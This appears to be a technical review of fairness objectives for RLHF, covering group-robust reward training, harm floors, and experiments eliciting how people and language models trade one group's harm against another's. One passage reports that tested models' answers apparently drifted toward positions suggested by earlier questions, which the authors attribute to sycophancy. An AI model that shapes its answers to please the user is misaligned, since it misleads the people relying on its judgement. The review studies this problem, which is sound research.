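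In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons. It then trains the language model to maximise the lowest of the groups' average rewards, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. If the developer doesn't know the groups, a clustering algorithm can first sort the annotators into groups. The objective is egalitarian welfare, with the zero of each group's fitted reward as its baseline. Comparisons don't determine that zero, so the group with the lowest fitted reward may not be the worst served.

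Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found another weakness in MaxMin-RLHF when they repeated one of its original experiments, in which a language model wrote film reviews. The majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred concise ones. As the minority's share of the data shrank, the reviews suited it less, and the minority needed to supply about 20% of the data to come close to parity with the majority. MaxMin-RLHF gives priority to the worst-served group but learns that group's preferences only from its own comparisons. When there are few comparisons, the method may train the model to satisfy preferences that the group doesn't have.

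Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the same objective but changes the reward model. It learns a small set of features from everyone's comparisons and represents each group's reward as its own mixture of those features. The bound on the estimation error then shrinks with the size of the whole dataset instead of the group's part of it. For a group that provides 1% of the comparisons, the bound is about ten times smaller, other things being equal. The method must still learn each group's mixture from that group's own comparisons, so the gain depends on how much the groups have in common. It also lowers the estimated rewards to allow for uncertainty.

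Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods with simulated groups. In the first task, a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, continued film reviews. The majority's score rewarded brevity, and the minority's was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. In the second task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems. The majority's score was 80% brevity and 20% correctness, and the minority's was 80% step-by-step explanation and 20% correctness. The table shows the minority's average score.

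| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A model trained with the groups' true scores reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, so both methods missed much of the possible gain. Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. On the mathematics task, separate reward models did better at minority shares of 15% and 20%, which fits the earlier finding by Cousins and colleagues that a group with enough data can be better off with its own model. But the MaxMin-RLHF scores on that task rise and fall irregularly as the minority grows, so some of the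 differences may come from chance variation between training runs. The main results cover only the minority and don't show what the majority gave up.

Identifying the worst-served group takes extra data. In the analysis by Mukherjee and colleagues, the amount of data that guarantees a good result grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ measures how clearly the worst-served group differs from the next one, so halving Δ multiplies the amount by about 16. They measure this difference by entropy, which is high when a group's ideal model spreads its probability over many answers, and they state that the group with the lowest reward always has the highest entropy. This can be true only if each group's reward scale has a fixed zero point, because adding 100 to all of one group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward but doesn't change any group's entropy. Where the claim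 does hold, a group with no strong preference between answers would, oddly, count as the worst-served because its entropy is high.

### Minimising the worst group's training loss

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu et al., 2024) measures harm instead. It builds on DPO, whose training loss is the cross-entropy of the language model's implied predictions of people's choices. The method minimises the highest group loss, so it uses egalitarian malfare measured from zero loss. It is abbreviated GRPO, as is an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.

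Training works like a game between the language model and a set of group weights. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw a comparison from one group, and multiply that group's weight by an exponential function of the loss on it, adjusted for the group's size.
2. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on that comparison, taking a larger step if the group has a larger weight.

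The weights accumulate, so a group whose loss stays high gains more and more influence over training. For a simplified class of models, Ramesh and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium, a point at which neither side can improve its position.

The method also adds the user's group to the prompt, so the model can give blunt answers to one group and gentle answers to another. An ideal model would then not have to trade one group's satisfaction against another's. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, in this setting, maximising the lowest group's penalised reward has the same solution as ordinary training. Protecting the worst-served group makes a difference only because real models have limited capacity and data, and may fit some groups better than others. The method therefore does little to settle a conflict over a single answer that everyone must share. It also requires the developer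 to know each user's group when the system is in use.

Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned language models on data about the opinions of different groups around the world. Compared with ordinary training, their method significantly improved results for the worst-performing groups and narrowed the gaps in loss between groups. They acknowledge that focusing on the worst case may be too conservative and lower average performance. They also explore an objective that balances worst-case and average performance.

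A more basic problem is that the training loss measures how predictable a group is. The noisy group from the earlier example, whose loss cannot fall below 0.60, could have the highest loss throughout training, so its weight would keep growing even though more training could not help it.

### Finding hidden groups and minimising regret

Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this problem by minimising the highest regret. They also assume that the developer knows which comparisons came from the same annotator but doesn't know the groups.

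The first stage of the method infers hidden types of annotator. The developer chooses the number of types and trains one language model for each. The algorithm then alternates between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each type and retraining each type's model, giving more weight to the annotators who probably belong to it. Suppose there are two equally common types, and an annotator has made five choices. If the first type's model gave each choice a probability of 80% and the second type's model gave each 40%, the five choices together are 2^5 = 32 times as likely under the first model. The algorithm would therefore estimate a 97% chance that the annotator belongs to the first type.

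The second stage trains a single model for everyone. A type's regret is how much less reward it gets from this shared model than it would from its own. Because training penalises each type's own model for drifting, the shared model can sometimes give a type more reward than its own model does. The method counts such negative regrets as zero. Exact training would require the developer to keep every type's model in memory while constantly generating new answers. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore use an approximation that retrains the model on the original comparisons and repeatedly raises the weight of types with high regret.

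Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, this method gives no special priority to a type that no model could satisfy. But the result depends on the algorithm finding the right types. If it merges a small type with a large one, the average hides the small type's regret, and the fairness criterion cannot protect that type.

Comparisons between two answers may not be enough to find the types. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with a population in which half the users have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. If half strongly prefer longer answers and half strongly prefer shorter ones, every comparison between two answers splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared about length. The table shows what happens if each person instead picks a favourite from three answers, assuming that each step in length changes an individual's reward by 3 points.

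| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half prefer longer answers, half prefer shorter ones | 48% | 5% | 48% |
| Nobody cares about length | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The two populations now look completely different. In this example, asking each person for several two-way comparisons would also help, because someone who picks a long answer once would usually do so again. This does not work in general. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that three-way choices are enough, assuming that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the choices on offer vary sufficiently. In their experiments, training on three-way choices also worked better than training on two-way ones.

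*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the question of whether a split vote in a two-way comparison reflects lasting differences between people, or arises because people without a clear preference had to choose one of the two answers. In the second case, an algorithm that looks for types of people could protect groups that don't exist.

### Describing a system by its impact

In Wojtowicz and colleagues' approach, the developer instead maximises average welfare but limits how much any person or group may be harmed. They first describe a system by its effects on people.

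Suppose each question has two possible answers, which differ in features such as bluntness and detail. For question z, let a_z be the list of differences between the first answer's features and the second's. Person n's preferences are a list of weights θ_n on the same features, so getting the first answer instead of the second is worth a_z · θ_n to that person (multiply the matching entries and add them up). If the system gives the first answer with probability q_z, its *impact vector* is

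ψ = average over questions of a_z (q_z − 1/2)

Person n's welfare, relative to choosing between the answers at random, is θ_n · ψ, where θ_n is the person's weights and ψ is the system's impact vector. If the weights are right, the impact vector is therefore all a developer needs to know about the system to calculate its effect on any person.

Suppose there are two equally common types of question. In one, the first answer is 4 points blunter than the second, and in the other, it is 4 points more detailed. The entries of ψ are then 2q_1 − 1 and 2q_2 − 1. Each ranges from −1, if the system never gives the first answer, to 1, if it always does. One group has 60% of users and weights of 3 on bluntness and 1 on detail. The other group has 40% of users and weights of −2 and 1. Both groups like detail, so every system in the table always gives the more detailed answer.

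| System | Share of blunt answers | Larger group's welfare | Smaller group's welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| Highest average with nobody below −0.5 | 87.5% | 3.25 | −0.5 | 1.75 |
| Highest average with nobody below 0 | 75% | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Highest average with nobody below 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copying a random annotator | 60% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

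Without a limit on harm, the smaller group does worse than it would if the system chose answers at random.

The calculation is easy because welfare is a linear function of ψ and the possible impacts form a convex set, so any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. In the example, this set is a square. The developer can find the best point in the set by linear programming, a standard method that also works with many features and many people. The paper's main theorem shows that each impact inside the set corresponds to exactly one setting of the model's relevant parameters, and that a model can come as close as one likes to the impacts on the edge.

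The last row of the table shows RLHF in this framework. If training and deployment involve the same mix of questions, a single preference model fitted to everyone's comparisons has the same impact as copying the choice of a random annotator for each question. In the example, this treats the smaller group better than choosing the highest average does. But the result applies to a system that uses the fitted probabilities directly. If the developer instead trains a language model to strongly favour high rewards, as in the first section, the share of blunt answers rises from 60% towards 100%.

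### Setting a limit on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues set a *floor* for each person, the lowest welfare the system may give them. They prove that, for any floors the system can meet, the best system also maximises a weighted average of welfare in which person n's weight rises from w_n to w_n + η_n. The extra weight η_n is zero for anyone whose welfare is above their floor. In the example with a floor of 0, the smaller group's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.9. The groups' opposing views on bluntness then cancel out, because 0.6 × 3 = 0.9 × 2. The extra 0.5 also means that raising the smaller group's floor by one point lowers average welfare by half a point.

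They suggest four choices of floor:

- Nobody does worse than under a random choice between answers.
- Nobody does worse than under the rule that copies a random annotator.
- Nobody loses more than a fixed fraction of the most they could gain from any system.
- Nobody falls below the highest level that a system can guarantee to everyone at once.

The last choice makes the worst-off rule a special case. In the example, the highest level that both groups can reach is 1. If several systems share the same lowest welfare, this version picks the one with the highest average, so it never rejects an improvement that leaves nobody worse off.

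A developer can tell whether a system meets a floor of zero without knowing how one person's unit of utility compares with another's, a practical advantage that Wojtowicz and colleagues don't emphasise. A person's comparisons may not reveal their unit, but doubling all of their weights doesn't change whether their welfare is above or below zero. A limit set as a fraction of a person's own best possible gain has the same advantage, but the worst-off rule and the average that the system maximises both depend on how people's units compare.

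The framework also allows more flexible limits. Under a *public spirit* rule, people accept a personal loss if it brings a large enough gain to society. For a person with public spirit γ, the loss times (1 − γ) must be no more than the social gain times γ. In the example, compared with a random choice, the system with the highest average welfare leaves the smaller group 1 point worse off and raises average welfare by 2 points, so the group accepts it if γ is at least 1/3. Another rule limits how much everyone else may lose for the system to accommodate any one person.

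Floors can reward people for exaggerating. Suppose the smaller group reports a weight of −4 on bluntness instead of −2. To keep the group's reported welfare at zero, the system must cut the share of blunt answers from 75% to 62.5%, which raises the group's true welfare from 0 to 0.5. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF also rewards exaggeration when people's choices are noisy, because anyone who reports stronger preferences than they have gets more influence. Copying a random annotator doesn't reward exaggeration, because each annotator affects only the questions for which the system picks them, and does best by choosing honestly.

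### Kidneys, food, chatbots and trolleys

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their framework to four sets of human choices. In the first, people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the second, 19 people involved with a food charity each made 45 choices about where donations should go. In the third, 2,387 annotators from five countries compared language-model responses. The fourth came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose which of two groups to save in trolley problems.

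The table shows how well each person's estimated weights predicted choices the researchers had held back, how much people agreed, and how much average welfare the system would lose by copying a random annotator instead of maximising the average. Agreement is the average gap between the share of people who favour the more popular option and the share who favour the less popular one, so 0.66 corresponds to a split of 83% to 17%.

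| Type of choice | Choices predicted correctly | Agreement | Average welfare lost by copying a random annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model responses | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss was greater where people agreed less. In theory it can be almost total if a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else weakly prefers the opposite, but none of the four datasets had that pattern. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features counted in favour of an option and differed over how much. In the other two, they often disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against an option. A limit on harm is most likely to matter when people disagree in this way, because a feature that benefits one person can harm another.

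The published results for harm limits concern the language-model responses. Without limits, some annotators did worse than under a random choice, whether the system maximised average welfare, followed RLHF or even copied a random annotator. With limits, nobody's estimated welfare fell below the limit, but the average declined as the limit became stricter. Most of this decline came from protecting a few people. Removing any one of them from the data would have removed their limit and made everyone else better off. The pattern was similar when the limit was 5% of each person's own best possible gain.

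These results depend on how well the researchers estimated people's preferences. A floor protects a person's estimated welfare, so someone whose weights were estimated wrongly may still be harmed. For trolley problems, the estimates predicted choices only about ten percentage points better than guessing. The researchers modelled utility as a simple weighted sum and also tested adding squared terms. This clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation, where ignoring those terms would lower average welfare by about 1%.

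Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how a system should choose between pairs of recorded options, rather than training a language model to write its own answers. Their guarantees would apply exactly if a developer kept a model's internal features fixed and trained only a final linear layer. If training also changes the features, as it usually does in RLHF, they hold only approximately.

### Why a cap on harm is not a malfare objective

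Malfare minimisation and a cap on harm can treat a small group very differently, even though the cap can look like a form of malfare minimisation. Suppose a developer in the blunt-answers example minimises malfare with p = 2, measuring each group's disutility by its regret.

| Smaller group's share of users | Share of blunt answers with a floor of 0 | Share of blunt answers under malfare with p = 2 |
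|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75% | 77% |
| 1% | 75% | 99.6% |

When the smaller group contains 40% of users, the floor and minimising malfare give almost the same result. When it contains 1%, the floor still requires the system to hold back a quarter of its blunt answers, which lowers average welfare from 3.95 to about 2.48, while minimising malfare leaves the small group almost as badly off as if the developer ignored it. The floor applies however few people it protects, so protecting a single person can greatly lower everyone else's welfare, whereas malfare with a finite exponent weights harm by the number of people who suffer it.

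The two methods also differ in how priority changes with welfare. In malfare minimisation, a group's priority rises gradually as its disutility rises. Under a cap, people above their floor get no extra priority, however large the gap between them and the best-served group. If someone would fall below the floor, their priority rises by as much as it takes to prevent this. The choice of system can therefore depend on a tiny difference. With a floor of 0, if one system leaves someone at −0.001 and another leaves them at 0, only the second is allowed, even if the first is much better for everyone else. This conflicts with the continuity axiom, but it suits a developer who believes that some harms should not be weighed against ordinary benefits.

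Measuring harm from a random choice and counting every improvement as zero harm would combine the two ideas, but a malfare function could not then distinguish between systems that harm no group. In the example, any system that always gives detailed answers and is blunt between a third and three-quarters of the time would have zero malfare, although the larger group's welfare ranges from 0 to 2.5 across these systems. The cap avoids this problem because it is combined with a welfare objective, which selects the system with the highest average. However, a developer can set floors that no system can meet, whereas a malfare objective still ranks the available systems.

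### Comparing the methods

The table sorts the methods by how they combine the groups' scores. The exponent is that of the corresponding power mean.

| Method | Framing | Exponent | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF and DPO | Neither, in general (Borda count) | None | A random alternative from the comparison pool |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Welfare | Minus infinity | The arbitrary zero of each group's fitted reward |
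| SharedRep-RLHF | Welfare | Minus infinity | The arbitrary zero of each group's fitted reward |
| Group Robust Preference Optimization | Malfare | Infinity | Zero training loss |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Malfare | Infinity | Each type's own model |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues, with a cap on harm | Welfare with a floor for each person or group | 1 | A random choice between two answers |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues, with the highest possible floor | Welfare | Minus infinity, with ties broken by the average | A random choice between two answers |

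None of these methods trains a language model with a malfare exponent strictly between 1 and infinity, but they are only a few examples from a fast-growing literature, and others may do so. Cousins's experiments with such exponents used much simpler classifiers.

Such a method would need only a small change to existing ones. When a developer minimises malfare with exponent p, each training step weights group i in proportion to w_i s_i^(p − 1), where w_i is the group's share of the population and s_i is its current loss. At p = 2, the weight is proportional to the group's population share times its loss. A developer could use these weights in place of the accumulated ones in Group Robust Preference Optimization. Measuring regret instead of loss could still reverse which group has more influence, as in the earlier example of exponentially tilted loss.

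## How do people and language models trade one group's harm against another's?

A developer who wants a compromise between the average and the worst case has to choose an exponent, which the axioms don't determine. One option is to ask people which trade-offs they accept and calculate the exponent from their answers. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions, since its advice on budgets or disaster relief may already favour some trade-offs over others.

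### Recovering an exponent from choices

In *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026) describe a method for measuring how a decision-maker trades one group's harm against another's. They assume the decision-maker ranks outcomes by power-mean malfare, with known group weights and an unknown exponent of at least 1. In each question, the decision-maker sees how much two outcomes harm each group and picks the better outcome. The answer rules out some exponents, and the next question splits the ones that remain.

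Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and disutility runs from 0 to 1. One outcome gives the first group a disutility of 1 and the second group 0. The other gives both groups 0.75. The malfare of the unequal outcome is 0.5^(1/p), which rises from 0.5 at p = 1 towards 1 as p grows. It exceeds 0.75, the malfare of the equal outcome, only if p is above 2.41, so someone who prefers the equal outcome has a p above 2.41. Asking that person again with the equal disutility raised to 0.875 would show whether their p is above or below 5.19. For someone who prefers the unequal outcome, lowering the equal disutility to 0.625 would show whether their p is above or below 1.47.

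The search needs a measure of how far apart two exponents are, and simple subtraction works badly because 50 and 60 lead to nearly the same choices while 1 and 2 do not. Becquey and colleagues use the largest difference in malfare that the two exponents can produce for any outcome. For p above q, this is the largest value of

w^(1/p) − w^(1/q)

where w is the combined weight of any set of groups. With two equal groups, the only weight that matters is 0.5. The distance from p = 1 to p = 2 is then 0.21, and the distance from p = 10 to infinity is only 0.07.

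The whole range, from p = 1 to infinity, has a length of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Each answer halves the remaining range, and the search can stop when the midpoint is within 0.0001 of every exponent left. The remaining length must then be at most 0.0002, which is 1/2,500 of the starting length, so the search takes 12 questions. By the bounds that Becquey and colleagues prove, 100 equal groups would need only 13.

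These numbers assume that every answer is correct. If each answer had a 5% chance of being wrong, 46% of 12-question searches would contain at least one mistake. A mistake on the first question would leave the estimate on the wrong side of 2.41, whatever the later answers were. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) allows for such mistakes by estimating a model's preferences together with the noise in its choices and its lapse rate. The prior mean for the lapse rate is 20%.

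The method also assumes that the decision-maker uses the stated weights. Suppose a utilitarian sympathises with the first group and gives it a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5. In the first question, this person would be indifferent between the two outcomes, like an impartial person with an exponent of 2.41. Swapping the groups' names would distinguish the two people, because the utilitarian would then accept the unequal outcome far more readily. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) considers power means with both known and unknown weights.

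### Four language models and two starting points

Becquey and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout with dilemmas such as how to distribute disaster relief. They ran 100 experiments, varied the group weights between runs, and started each search at either p = 1 or p = ∞. The searches took ten questions or fewer on average and never more than 25. The average can be below 12 because 12 is the number needed in the worst case.

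The search's starting point strongly affected the results. In the disaster scenario, all four models came out as approximately utilitarian when the search began at p = 1, and tended to be more egalitarian when it began at p = ∞. The models also differed, with Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 leaning towards the average in this scenario and Llama 4 towards the worst-served group.

A binary search always ends with some exponent, even if the answers come from tossing a coin, so the speed of the search is no evidence that these models have stable values. It would be better evidence if searches that started in different places reached the same exponent, but they generally did not. Becquey and colleagues suspect that the cause is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give answers that seem likely to please the user. The early questions may suggest a position, and the model's later answers then stay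 consistent with it. They propose asking some random dilemmas first.

Another possibility is that a model has consistent values that no single exponent can describe. For example, someone might follow the rule from an earlier section that minimises the weighted sum of s + 10s², where s is the share of answers a group rejects. This person faces a choice between harming one of two equal groups and harming both equally. If the group harmed alone rejects 1% of answers, the person's choices imply an exponent of 1.07. If it rejects all of them, they imply 1.89. Two searches that used harms of different sizes would therefore find different exponents for the same perfectly consistent person. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) defends rules of this general kind for problems such as medical triage. Under one of its axioms, an unequal outcome that is better than an equal one must remain better when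 everyone's utility shrinks in proportion, so concern about inequality can rise but not fall as the stakes grow.

A test could help separate these explanations by reporting how well the best exponent fits all of a model's answers. *EconEvals* (2025) does something similar for patience. It finds the interest rate that best explains a model's choices and scores how far the choices depart from it. In a separate test, a model weighs efficiency against equality when assigning workers to tasks. *EconEvals* also checks whether the model can pursue either goal alone, because otherwise a model that is bad at arithmetic could appear to have unusual values.

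### Newer tests

The four models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. More recent tests cover newer models but do not estimate a malfare exponent. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared several models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, with 150 people. Each question divided ten items among four pirates and asked one of them to judge their share. Each model answered the same questions as each person, in the same order. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matched person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller model.

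The wording of the question also mattered. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of Phi-4 and two DeepSeek models when the models could see everyone's share. These models usually applied a standard of fairness when asked whether their own share was acceptable, but reasoned more about their own gain when asked whether they wanted to swap with another pirate. Models almost never accepted a swap that would leave them worse off and someone else better off, although people sometimes did. These are judgements about one's own share, so they do not show how a model would choose between two groups of strangers.

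In two other tests, models allocated money. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) found that models had a strong utilitarian tendency that often led to severe inequality, but that persuasion could shift their allocations. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), 14 models gave people whose need had structural causes $469 more, on average, than people who had caused their own need. People who had caused their own need received $691 more than people whose need had a stigmatised cause. A power mean with fixed weights cannot represent this pattern, because it depends only on how badly off people are, not on why. An exponent estimated from realistic stories could therefore mix priority for the worst-off with views about who deserves help.

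### Do people prefer the sum or the product?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that would shorten waiting times or journeys, lower costs or lengthen lives for three equally large groups. In one scenario, one proposal would save the groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit, and another would save each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but Nash welfare favours the second because it has the larger product (about 133,000 against 10,000).

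The main experiment used 18 scenarios in which the two rules disagreed. Each scenario was set in four contexts, and three respondents answered each version, giving 216 answers per condition. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart whose areas matched the sums, a chart whose volumes matched the products, or both. GPT-4 answered the same questions, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of the charts. Random guessing would select each proposal 33% of the time.

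| Aid | People choosing the larger product | People choosing the larger sum | GPT-4 choosing the larger product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 88% |
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 83% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 93% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 90% |

People clearly preferred the product to the sum, even with the chart that made the sum easier to see. GPT-4 never chose the larger sum in these cases. Claude 3 behaved similarly, while davinci-002, an older and weaker model, answered at random.

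It is less clear that anyone was following the product rule. In other scenarios, both rules favoured the same proposal, so someone following either rule should always have chosen it. People chose it only 42% of the time without charts, and 64% to 76% with them. GPT-4 chose it 65% of the time with the description of volumes, and 40% to 45% otherwise. Yet GPT-4 could usually find the largest sum or product when Moore and colleagues asked for it directly. GPT-4 may have been looking for the most even proposal. That would often lead it to the larger product when the rules disagree, but could lead it to a different proposal from the one both rules favour when that one is uneven.

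People's choices also fit many exponents. In the medical costs example, every welfare function with an exponent below about 0.53 favours saving each group $51, and so does malfare with an exponent above about 1.58 if disutility is the shortfall from $101. Preferring the equal proposal therefore shows some concern for the worst-off group, but not whether people think in terms of welfare or malfare. Moore and colleagues found that when the proposal that maximised the product differed from the one that maximised the lowest benefit, people preferred the former, which is evidence against the most extreme rule. They also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality. People preferred the product at most sizes of the penalty, but at two fairly mild settings both rules always favoured the same proposal, so the experiment could not show which rule fits people's choices better.

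Participants saw how much a proposal would shorten each group's wait, by 51 days for example, but not how long the wait would still be, so they could not give priority to the group with the longest wait. The sample was also selective, because only 646 of 3,239 online workers in the United States passed the chart-reading test, and some of them later failed attention checks.

How much the choice of rule matters in practice depends on the data. When Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing datasets, the rules disagreed in 0.7% of cases from the Moral Machine and 15% of cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of everyday moral dilemmas.

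### Do people divide losses more equally than gains?

Most evidence on losses comes from two games. In the *dictator game*, one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. In the *ultimatum game*, the other person can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. To study losses, researchers typically give each player $10 and have them divide a loss of $10. A dictator who imposes $6 of the loss on the other player leaves that player with $4.

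*Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) pooled 6,951 observations from 33 studies. Dictators who divided losses left the other player 39% of the money, compared with 28% in an earlier review of games where they divided gains. Different people took part in the two sets of studies, so Cochard and Flage also compared gains and losses within the same studies.

| Decision | Effect of dividing losses, in standard deviations |
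|---|---|
| Dictators' generosity | 0.18 higher |
| Offers in the ultimatum game | 0.13 higher (not statistically significant) |
| Lowest offer that receivers accept | 0.39 higher |

An effect of 0.18 is small. If generosity follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen dictator dividing a loss is more generous than one dividing a gain about 55% of the time. Individual studies often miss an effect of this size. Of the 18 dictator-game comparisons that Cochard and Flage list, seven found significantly more generosity with losses, ten found no significant difference, and one found significantly less. The effect on receivers is larger, varies little between studies, and fits the experiments in *Sharing losses and sharing gains*, which found that people demanded more fairness when they shared losses. *Prosocial Gains and Losses* attributes such results to a "do-no-harm" principle, under which people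 are reluctant to hurt others for their own benefit.

Another kind of dictator game suggests the opposite. In *Redistribution Over Gains and Losses*, Drouvelis and Gavassa-Pérez (2024) gave each participant 11 choices about gains and 11 matching choices about losses. In one choice about gains, the dictator could take £10 and leave the other person nothing, or give both £7. In the matching choice about losses, the dictator could lose nothing while the other person lost £10, or have both lose £3. If both people start the loss version with £10, they end up with the same amounts as in the gain version.

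Participants were more selfish when dividing losses than when dividing gains. In a representative sample of 348 people in the United Kingdom, they were about 5 to 7 percentage points less likely to choose the equal outcome for losses. Among 305 students, the overall rate hardly differed, but when dividing losses, students tended to need a better equal outcome before they would choose it. Drouvelis and Gavassa-Pérez report that every earlier paper using this design, or a related one that lets dictators take money, also found more selfishness over losses. Cochard and Flage excluded such games from their analysis. The findings therefore replicate fairly well within each type of game, but they don't justify a general claim that people divide losses more equally than gains.

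Neither type of game reveals much about the exponent. When the total is fixed, every welfare function with an exponent below 1 and every malfare function with an exponent above 1 recommends an equal split, so a dictator who keeps more is showing selfishness rather than a different view of how to combine harms. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) describes the same problem in a study that estimated an exponent for Yale Law School students from how they divided money between themselves and others. About 78% put their own income first, so the exponent partly reflected self-interest. The paper instead has MBA students divide money between two other people. In *Valuation of gains and losses, fairness and negotiation outcomes*, participants acted as arbitrators in disputes over gains or losses.

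In *Biases in choices about fairness*, Michaelson varied how many members of a group would gain or lose and by how much. People's judgements of fairness showed several biases known from risky choices and described by *prospect theory*, in which people feel losses more strongly than gains but become less sensitive to each extra unit as a loss grows. If this declining sensitivity applied fully to other people's losses, one large loss would seem less bad than two losses of half the size. People would then prefer to concentrate harm on one group, which corresponds to a malfare exponent below 1. The transfer principle forbids such exponents, and Becquey and colleagues would not find them because their search starts at 1.

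### Testing both framings on the same people

No study described here asks the same people to choose between the same outcomes for groups, described first as benefits and then as harms. Drouvelis and Gavassa-Pérez come closest. Their participants played both versions of the game and also rated other dictators' choices as impartial observers. They blamed dictators equally in both versions for choosing the unequal outcome, but praised them more for choosing the equal one when it involved gains. However, they were rating a person's conduct, and the two versions differed in both wording and what people had at the start.

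A cleaner test could use the four systems from an earlier section. System A satisfies one of two equal groups with 99% of its answers and the other with 81%, while B satisfies each group with 89%. System C satisfies the first group with 19% and the second with 1%, while D satisfies each with 9%. Each participant would choose between A and B and between C and D twice, once after seeing the share of answers each group accepts and once after seeing the share it rejects.

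| Rule | A or B | C or D |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | A | C |
| Nash welfare | A | D |
| Malfare with p = 2 | B | C |
| Worst-served group only | B | D |

Someone with a settled view would make the same two choices under both wordings, and those choices would show which of the four rules best fits their view. But a person who reacts to the ratio between the numbers they are shown might choose A and D when reading acceptance rates, and B and C when reading rejection rates. That person would have no stable preference between welfare and malfare for a developer to follow.

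The test would have to keep the outcomes, group sizes and available options the same in both versions. Both should state that the scale runs from 0% to 100%, and neither should suggest that a group has gained or lost something compared with an existing system. Participants should belong to neither group. Researchers would need to randomise the order of the versions and leave enough time between them that people don't repeat their earlier answers. The averages within each pair differ by only one percentage point, which many participants might ignore, so a real survey would probably need several pairs with larger differences.

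The same design would work for language models, which can answer each question in a new conversation with no memory of the previous ones. This would remove one suspected cause of the conflicting exponents that Becquey and colleagues found, the influence of earlier questions on later answers.
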